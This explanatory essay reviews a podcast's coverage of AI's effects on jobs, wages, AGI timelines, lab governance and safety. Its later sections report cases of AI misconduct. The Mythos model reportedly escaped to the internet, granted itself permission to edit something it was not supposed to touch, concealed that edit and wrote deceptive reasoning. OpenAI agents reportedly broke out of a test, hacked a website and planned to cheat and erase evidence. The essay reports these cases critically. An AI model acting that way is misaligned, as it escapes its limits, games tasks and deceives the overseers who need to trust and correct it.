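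No single firm has much reason to fix the training problem. A law firm that keeps training juniors pays the whole cost, and a rival can hire them away once they are useful. It can therefore make sense for each firm to cut junior jobs, even though all of them may lack senior lawyers in ten years. The shortage would not matter to firms if AI learned to do the senior work too, but there would still be fewer jobs for juniors.

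Mollick and Thompson also talked about students who perform better with AI but learn less. Cal Newport had told Thompson in August 2025 that students writing long papers were using AI more for ideas and structure than for sentences, and so were skipping much of the thinking the assignment is meant to teach. A related worry, from the June 2026 episode on 400,000 essays, is that AI makes people's ideas more alike.

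### Three scenarios for jobs

On February 13, 2026, Thompson asked Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic to consider three scenarios. In the first, AI displaces hardly anyone. Spreadsheets, for example, automated a lot of calculation, and then nearly every office worker began using them. In the second, the changes are large but slow. The telephone was invented in 1876 but didn't reach half of American households until the 1940s. Electricity also took decades to spread, partly because factory owners had built their plants on top of steam engines. In the third scenario, AI moves very fast.

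Tyrangiel gave two reasons to take the fast scenario seriously. AI can help install other AI, whereas electricity needed people to build the grid. Investors also want a return on the billions that large companies have spent. Chief executives told him that they liked their workers and would rather take their time, but that Wall Street had no patience for that. The quickest way to show results is to cut jobs, even if the automation is not ready.

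He worries more about pressure from investors. This is the better argument, because companies under that pressure could lay people off before AI is capable of doing the work. Those layoffs would also be easier to reverse, since a company that cuts too deeply has to hire again.

The episode shares its title with Tyrangiel's cover story, *America Isn't Ready for What AI Will Do to Jobs* (2026). In the episode notes, Thompson asked why nobody in politics seemed to be paying close enough attention. His complaint is fair, but being ready means something different in each scenario. According to SIEPR's review, a transformation over three years could displace many workers at once, while one over 20 years would give workers and the government more time to adapt.

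The economist Alex Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that slow job losses may be among the worst outcomes politically. He thinks a sudden rise of two or three percentage points in unemployment would count as a national emergency and get a quick response, while a slow decline in people's pay might not. Automatic exchanges replaced American telephone operators over about 20 years, and many of the operators ended up in worse-paid work.

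### Imas's case against mass job loss

Thompson interviewed Imas, a University of Chicago professor, for *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* on May 12, 2026. By June, Imas was also director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, so he too now works for a company with a stake in the answer. Thompson said they would spend most of the interview explaining why an AI jobs apocalypse was "implausible", but first asked him for the best argument that it could happen.

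Imas began with David Ricardo, an economist who lived through the Industrial Revolution. Ricardo at first expected machines to make everybody better off by lowering prices. Around 1820, in a chapter called "On Machinery", he changed his mind and asked what would happen to the workers machines replaced. His fears did not come true, but in 1989 the economist Paul Samuelson argued in "Ricardo Was Right" that technology could harm workers in the way Ricardo had feared.

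Imas credits the best modern version to Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch. In his version, AI makes existing goods cheap and also creates new ones, such as immersive entertainment and foods nobody has thought of yet. People spend more and more of their money on the new goods, and workers' share of national income, now about 60 percent, falls toward zero.

This argument depends on the new goods. If AI only made more of the same things, labor's share could rise. Trammell shows why in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, using a formula for a consumer's satisfaction:

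u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods (quantity K) can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services (quantity L), but each extra unit adds less than the one before, and prices follow the value of the last unit. With one unit of each, people spend about 9 percent of their money on human services. With ten units of machine-made goods and still one of human services, that share rises to about 99 percent, because people already have nearly all the machine-made goods they want and would pay almost nothing for more.

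Trammell does not expect this to happen, because people keep finding new things to buy, though he accepts that it could go either way. He told Patel to imagine a Mongolian in the distant past trying to predict spending in a world with far more machines. The Mongolian might expect people to get all the yurts, yogurt and horses they could want and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers has stayed negligible.

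Even if he is right, labor's share of income could shrink without causing mass unemployment. If the economy grew a hundredfold while that share fell from 60 percent to 6, total pay would still rise tenfold. Workers could keep their jobs, though they would fall far behind the owners of capital.

Imas begins his reply with Starbucks, which automated much of the work in its stores in the early 2020s to serve customers faster and make every coffee taste the same. A few years later its chief executive decided that this had gone too far, and brought back baristas and handwritten names on cups. Imas's *What will be scarce?* (2026) uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value comes partly from the person providing them. Imas argues that as AI makes other things cheap, human involvement will stay scarce and people will keep paying for it.

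One company's reversal is weak support for such a general claim. Fortune (2026) lists ceramic mugs and comfortable seating among the changes at Starbucks, so it is hard to tell how much of the appeal came from having more staff. People also go to cafés partly to be around other people, so a preference for human staff there may not extend to work like payroll. Customers who disliked the automation of the early 2020s might still accept a better machine, or one that sold coffee at half the price.

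Imas described better evidence to Patel. He and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay for an art print, with real money at stake. People offered much more for a one-off print made by a person than for one made by AI. When the researchers said there were 500 copies, people offered much less for the human-made print but the same amount for the AI print. The experiment supports the idea that people prefer human work, but the preference seems to depend on a connection with a particular artist, which is discouraging for anyone whose work is sold in many copies.

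In the same conversation, Imas was more cautious than the title of Thompson's episode. He said the relational argument fails if people do not value human involvement enough or value it in too few jobs, and that the data to settle this do not exist. He wants to measure how much more people would pay to keep a human doing one task in an otherwise automated service, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis.

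His argument from history is stronger. Machines did take over the jobs that Ricardo worried about, yet the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is close to its record high. As goods became cheaper, people spent the savings on services, which created new work. Economists call the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work the lump-of-labor fallacy. But earlier machines replaced only some human abilities, and people fear that AI could replace nearly all of them.

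### Anthropic's changing message

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known forecast of mass job loss. He has said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to as much as 20 percent, perhaps within five years. On March 27, 2026, Thompson asked Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, whether he agreed. Clark said he did not, because the outcome is "a choice that we can make". He also said big changes in employment take a long time to filter through the economy. If AI did destroy many jobs, he reasoned, it would also create a lot of wealth, which could pay for more teachers and nurses.

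Only Clark's point about time directly challenges the forecast. Calling the outcome a choice may help a government see what it could do, but it gives no reason to expect the government to do it. The companies that cut jobs will not decide whether to hire more nurses.

Amodei soon sounded more hopeful himself. At an Anthropic event in New York on May 5, he recalled an argument from Imas and the economist Torsten Slok that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill people's time and makes them ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, connects this to the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal, because cheaper power led people to use more of it.

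If each worker produces ten times as much, employers need the same number of workers only if they can sell ten times as much. If sales only triple, seven in ten jobs disappear. Demand for software might grow tenfold, but demand for tax returns surely won't.

Amodei also warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption", so his new argument doesn't rule out his old forecast. Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei may have changed his tone because he had learned something new, or because predicting a bloodbath had become too damaging while Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

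### Is a jobs apocalypse implausible?

National figures for 2026 show no sign of one. The unemployment rate for all workers was 4.1 percent in June, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), and HRD America reported 4.0 percent for November. The rate among recent graduates was 5.7 percent in June, which is high but about the same as when Thompson first raised the alarm, despite more than a year of rapid progress in AI.

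SIEPR's review found that unemployment had risen slightly less since 2022 among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed (0.85 points). Only 5 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and as many of those reported gains as losses. Job postings for software developers had grown faster than those for other occupations over the previous year.

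These findings are compatible with the 19 percent gap among young workers. Even in the ADP records, total employment grew about 6 percent after November 2022, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4 percent. The government survey behind the unemployment comparison has a much smaller sample, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes, so it reveals little about a group as narrow as 23-year-old programmers. It also counts a graduate as employed if he gives up on programming and takes a job in a shop.

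Thompson's worry about young workers is consistent with his doubts about mass unemployment, because AI can make it much harder for a 23-year-old to start a career without putting tens of millions of people out of work. In April 2026, he summed up a year of reporting on whether AI was replacing young workers as yes, no, yes and no, and added, "Clear as mud." A month later, he called the loss of tens of millions of jobs and lasting high unemployment "implausible."

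The two views are still in some tension. The Stanford economists call young workers canaries because AI may affect them first, so anyone who finds their evidence compelling should take the larger danger a little more seriously. Calling a jobs apocalypse "implausible" is also a forecast, and most of the evidence for it concerns what AI has done so far. That evidence better supports the claim that the apocalypse has not started. Six days before the Imas episode, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson wrote that the case for AI as a normal technology seemed to fit much of the evidence, and then asked, "But what if it's wrong?" If AI becomes much more capable, a calm job market in 2026 would be weak evidence about the job market in 2030.

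## How soon might AI match human workers, and how dangerous could it be?

On November 18, 2025, after several episodes about a possible bubble, Thompson asked the economist Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia to assume that AI goes right and the frontier labs build AGI within a few years or a decade. Korinek, who used to study financial crises, said the boom felt very much like earlier manias, but he expected AI to matter more in the medium term than any previous invention.

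Korinek gave three reasons to take the labs' forecasts seriously. First, models have improved predictably as developers used more computing power, so we can extrapolate from that trend. Second, he writes regular guides to using AI in science, and he said the pace of progress had astonished him each time he wrote a new one. Third, the human brain is a network of neurons and has general intelligence, which suggests that an artificial network could have it too.

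The brain shows at most that AGI is possible, just as birds showed that flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an airplane. Korinek's own experience comes from research, where he knows enough to catch the mistakes. Only the curve could support a date for AGI, and he warned that such relationships sometimes stop holding.

Thompson objected that the labs spend billions more than they earn and need investors to believe that AI will be enormous, so it is no surprise that they predict AGI. Korinek replied that AGI is "still a bet" and that the labs' leaders would probably admit this in private. His answer is fair, but he didn't estimate how likely AGI is. The labs' motive to exaggerate is a good reason to look for evidence from people who aren't raising money, though it doesn't make the labs' forecasts false.

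### What would AGI do to wages and prices?

The episode's notes list "quiet AGI versus loud AGI" as a topic but don't define either term. Presumably, quiet AGI would spread through offices with little visible disruption, while loud AGI would upset jobs, prices and politics all at once. A government could respond to quiet AGI over many years but might have only months to respond to loud AGI.

Korinek and Thompson also discussed Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of services to become more expensive when other work becomes more productive. Suppose a furniture worker makes ten chairs a day, a barber gives ten haircuts a day, and each earns $100. Each chair or haircut then costs $10 in labor. New machines let the furniture worker make 100 chairs a day, and his pay rises to $1,000. The barber is no faster, but the barbershop must now pay him about $1,000 too, or he will leave for the factory.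 The labor cost of a haircut therefore rises to about $100, while that of a chair stays at $10.

AGI could produce an extreme version of this. Cognitive work would become very cheap, and people would spend more of their money on work that still needed a human, such as plumbing. But plumbers might not get a raise like the barber's, because he got his only when the factory wanted to hire him. If AI does the office work itself, former office workers will look for jobs as plumbers, and plumbers' pay could fall. Good enough robots would then also compete for those jobs. Imas's hope that people will keep paying for human involvement has the same problem, since demand for it would have to grow as fast as the number of people trying to supply it.

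The notes also mention policies that might prevent an "AGI Great Depression", but name none. The phrase suggests an economy that can produce more than ever while many people have lost the wages they would spend on its products. Any remedy would have to get income to those people, perhaps by taxing the owners of AI and paying everyone else. Clark later suggested to Thompson that governments could subsidize wages in jobs such as teaching and nursing. That would keep people in work, but governments would still have to be able to tax the new wealth.

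### Forecasts and measurements

A year after Korinek's interview, there is better evidence of how fast AI is improving. The independent evaluator METR estimates how long a task, measured by the time it takes a skilled human, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It calls this the model's time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, it would reach a working month of 160 hours around the end of August 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in about October 2028.

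This makes forecasts of AGI within a few years much easier to believe than they were when Thompson interviewed Korinek, but it does not confirm them. METR's tasks are largely software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Many jobs don't have checkable answers, although METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score work too. A time horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a worker.

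The extrapolation also assumes a steady pace, which recursive self-improvement would disrupt. In *How to Sound Like an Expert in the 5 Biggest AI Debates*, Thompson and Lee (2026) asked whether an explosion of it is coming in 2027. Their essay, published on November 23, presents both sides of each debate to prepare readers for family arguments at Thanksgiving, so neither side is necessarily Thompson's own view. In the case for "yes", they first admit that outsiders do not know what the best models can do, because the labs are using them privately to build new AI systems. That is a good reason to be uncertain, but it gives little support to any particular year.

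METR, which had access to internal Anthropic data that the public cannot see, estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thinks most of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research. AI is therefore already speeding up its own development, but people are still closely involved. Recursive self-improvement would require the process to run with little or no human help.

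A lot depends on which parts of the research AI can speed up. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI made the coding instant, research would go only twice as fast, because the experiments would take as long as before. To speed research up further, AI would have to choose better experiments or learn more from each one.

People who follow AI closely still disagree by more than a decade about when it might match human workers. In May, Thompson reported that Clark, who expects employment to change slowly, gives recursive self-improvement a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two researchers whether an intelligence explosion would make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not and expects superintelligence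 in 2027. Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Both think the chance is high enough that society needs a plan, which seems right even at Erdil's 20 percent.

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answered a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees no sign of this. Patel partly agreed. He has long argued that models are less useful because they lack basic learning abilities, and he thinks it is naive to conclude that today's systems can automate all white-collar work. The reader's experience is good evidence about current products, but Patel is forecasting what the labs will build next.

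The main alternative view is that AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the car. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in a 2025 essay that Thompson called one of the best and wisest he had seen on AI. They say it is normal for a technology to create bubbles, displace some jobs and go through a dangerous early period before regulation catches up. Thompson also cited the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI still could not do any job from 2022 from start to finish without supervision. METR's results challenge Chollet's argument more than Narayanan and Kapoor's, because a technology can work and still spread slowly, as electricity did when factories took decades to adopt it.

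### Why should private companies build it?

The hardest question Thompson asked Clark in March 2026 was why private companies should build AI for profit if it resembles nuclear weapons. Amodei had made a similar comparison in January, when he said that exporting advanced Nvidia chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Clark answered that AI is like a factory whose products range from scooters to nuclear weapons. Older industries made specific things for specific purposes, which he said was simpler. With AI, society has to decide how to govern the factory and which of its products people may have.

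Thompson was not satisfied, because he thought the nuclear comparison clearly supports keeping the technology out of private hands. Clark cited Anthropic's years of work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, a government agency, to test its models on nuclear technology and avoid releasing anything dangerous. Thompson then asked whether the comparison applies only to the parts of AI that resemble weapons, and not to those that help office workers make charts. Clark broadly agreed, and added that some abilities, such as speeding up biology, are valuable but too risky to release to everyone, so companies need to work out with governments and academics how to use them.

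Clark's answer explains how a responsible company might run the factory, but not why a company should own it. No government would let a private firm make nuclear weapons just because its other production lines made scooters. Clark also assumed that a company can separate dangerous products from useful ones, which is often hard with software. He did not say who would stop a company that did this badly.

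He could have argued that government control would be worse. Dean Ball had given Thompson some grounds for that view on March 9, in *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (Thompson, 2026). Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House from April to August 2025 and was the main staff author of its AI Action Plan, according to Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over using AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When contract talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it usually reserves for Chinese companies suspected of spying.

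As Thompson summarized it, Ball considered this a nearly tyrannical attack on private property. If the government can offer a company a deal and destroy it for saying no, then no company is really free to refuse. Ball's argument is stronger because he had helped write the same administration's AI policy. But he and Clark both face the problem that the more AI resembles a weapon, the better the government's reasons for wanting to control it, and Anthropic's own leaders had compared AI to a weapon.

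According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a California federal court ruled in August 2026 that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2-1 in September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

Ball said Biden's officials had prepared for heavy regulation later and treated AI as a race to build one huge model "after which everything is different", while Trump's officials cared more about getting businesses and government to use AI. Thompson noted that Trump had exempted tens of billions of dollars of AI equipment from his tariffs and promoted chip sales abroad, in some cases to China. He suggested, a little cheekily, that this made Trump more globalist than Biden.

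Yet Ball's larger point was that AI is advancing faster than many people admit and the government is unprepared. This fits poorly with his account of the policy he helped write. A plan to spread AI through the economy makes sense if adoption is the hard part, but it does much less to prepare for a sudden jump in what the best models can do.

The disagreement over whether AI is like a nuclear weapon, which Thompson asked Clark about, also affects the debate over selling American chips to China. One side in Thompson and Lee's essay compares advanced chips to enriched uranium. The other calls AI transformational but normal and wants the world to build on American technology.

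### The model Anthropic held back

*The Most Powerful and Dangerous AI Model Yet* (Thompson, 2026), which came out on April 21, discusses Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced two weeks earlier and decided not to release to the public. Thompson's guest, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, explained that training a model to write software also makes it good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, some more than 20 years old.

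Anthropic gave the model to about 40 technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Roose's near-term fear was that attackers with such a model could break into the systems of banks, hospitals and governments. Narayanan and Kapoor would call the contest between attackers and defenders normal, like the one between lockpicks and locks. But while a flaw can survive for decades when only a rare expert can find it, a hospital may have to fix it within days once anyone can find it with a prompt.

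Thompson acknowledged that holding back Mythos could be a way for Anthropic to advertise its own power. He countered that the model had produced the biggest jump in three years on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 40 tests of AI models. That shows Mythos was very capable, but a company can hold back a powerful model for safety and also benefit from the publicity.

In his notes, Thompson argued that AI companies, which had raced to release their models, now considered some too dangerous to publish. He also argued that the industry had gone from wondering whether anyone would pay for AI to being unable to meet demand. That shift in demand has partly reversed, because business spending on AI stalled in the summer. Companies still withhold some models, but this offers less protection than it seems to, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

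Thompson then read out some of the model's rare bad behaviors from a JPMorgan analysis. Mythos had worked out how to reach the internet and emailed a researcher who was eating a sandwich in a park. It had also given itself permission to edit something it was not supposed to touch and hidden what it had done. In some tasks it wrote deliberately fake reasoning. Thompson asked Roose what this could lead to if Anthropic released the model, and Roose talked about hackers. Hackers are a real but separate danger, and keeping Mythos away from them would not stop it from deceiving its own developers.

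### Warnings from inside the labs

By September 2026, the people building AI were giving such warnings constantly. More than 1,000 people, including Amodei and senior OpenAI researchers, had signed an open letter about "a real risk" of AI developing beyond human understanding or control. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) complained that most of them then went back to building more powerful AI. He imagined a future species reading these letters the way researchers now read a model's written reasoning, and concluding that the humans were "delusional, misaligned" and convinced they had no choice.

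While he was writing, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him but stayed at the company. This weakens Thompson's old objection that the labs predict AGI to please investors. Coxon gave up a job at one of the fastest-growing companies in history, and saying that the product may kill everyone seems unlikely to help sell shares. This shows that the researchers' fear is sincere, though they could still be wrong about how AI will develop.

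In March, Thompson told Clark that Ford did not sell the Model T by announcing how many people would die in car accidents. Clark replied that technology companies had lost the public's trust by making only rosy predictions, and that it would be negligent not to mention the risks. This is a good defense of speaking openly, but not a reason to keep building AI.

Rivalry is part of the reason. Roose returned on October 6 to discuss his book *The AGI Chronicles*. According to WKNO's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026), the world seemed that month to be waking up to warnings that rogue AI could kill everyone. Thompson asked Roose what Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind want, which books shaped them and how their rivalries drove the race. Incentives may matter more than personal feuds. A lab that expects a less careful rival to reach AGI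 first has a reason to keep going even if its leader would prefer to stop, and anyone who replaced that leader would face the same choice.

Thompson takes the danger seriously but is not a doomer. In the September essay, he asked whether the fears of the people building AI were justified or reflected misconceptions about AI and China. He has praised the argument that AI is a normal technology, but also worried that it is wrong. That is a reasonable response to the evidence, though it leaves open how much anyone should give up to slow AI down.

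### Which risks did the show examine?

*Plain English* has looked closely at the economic risks of AI. Thompson spent four episodes on whether investors will lose their money and more than four on jobs, with guests who disagreed and evidence that listeners could check. He spent most of one interview on attacks on software and another on the government's power over AI companies.

Part of Thompson's October 9 interview with Ashish Jha, a former White House COVID-19 coordinator, covered the risk that AI could help people obtain biological weapons. On October 27 Thompson interviewed Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. According to the notes, the movement's ideas now extend to the technologies people build, but the notes do not mention AI by name.

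The largest gap is the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue what people want. Developers train models by rewarding behavior that scores well. A model can score well by cheating without getting caught, so training may teach it to hide what it does. The problem gets harder as models improve, because developers learn less from testing a model that is good at hiding things.

The Ringer's episode notes from October 2025 to mid-May 2026 describe no episode devoted to this problem, and neither do Thompson's from October 6 to November 10, 2026. On the podcast, he came closest in the Mythos interview, when he listed the model's deceptions. His September newsletter essay went further. It begins with OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and hacked the website Hugging Face, while writing to each other about how to cheat on their tasks and erase the evidence. That case would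 make a good episode because listeners could follow what the agents did and then ask why their training had not prevented it.
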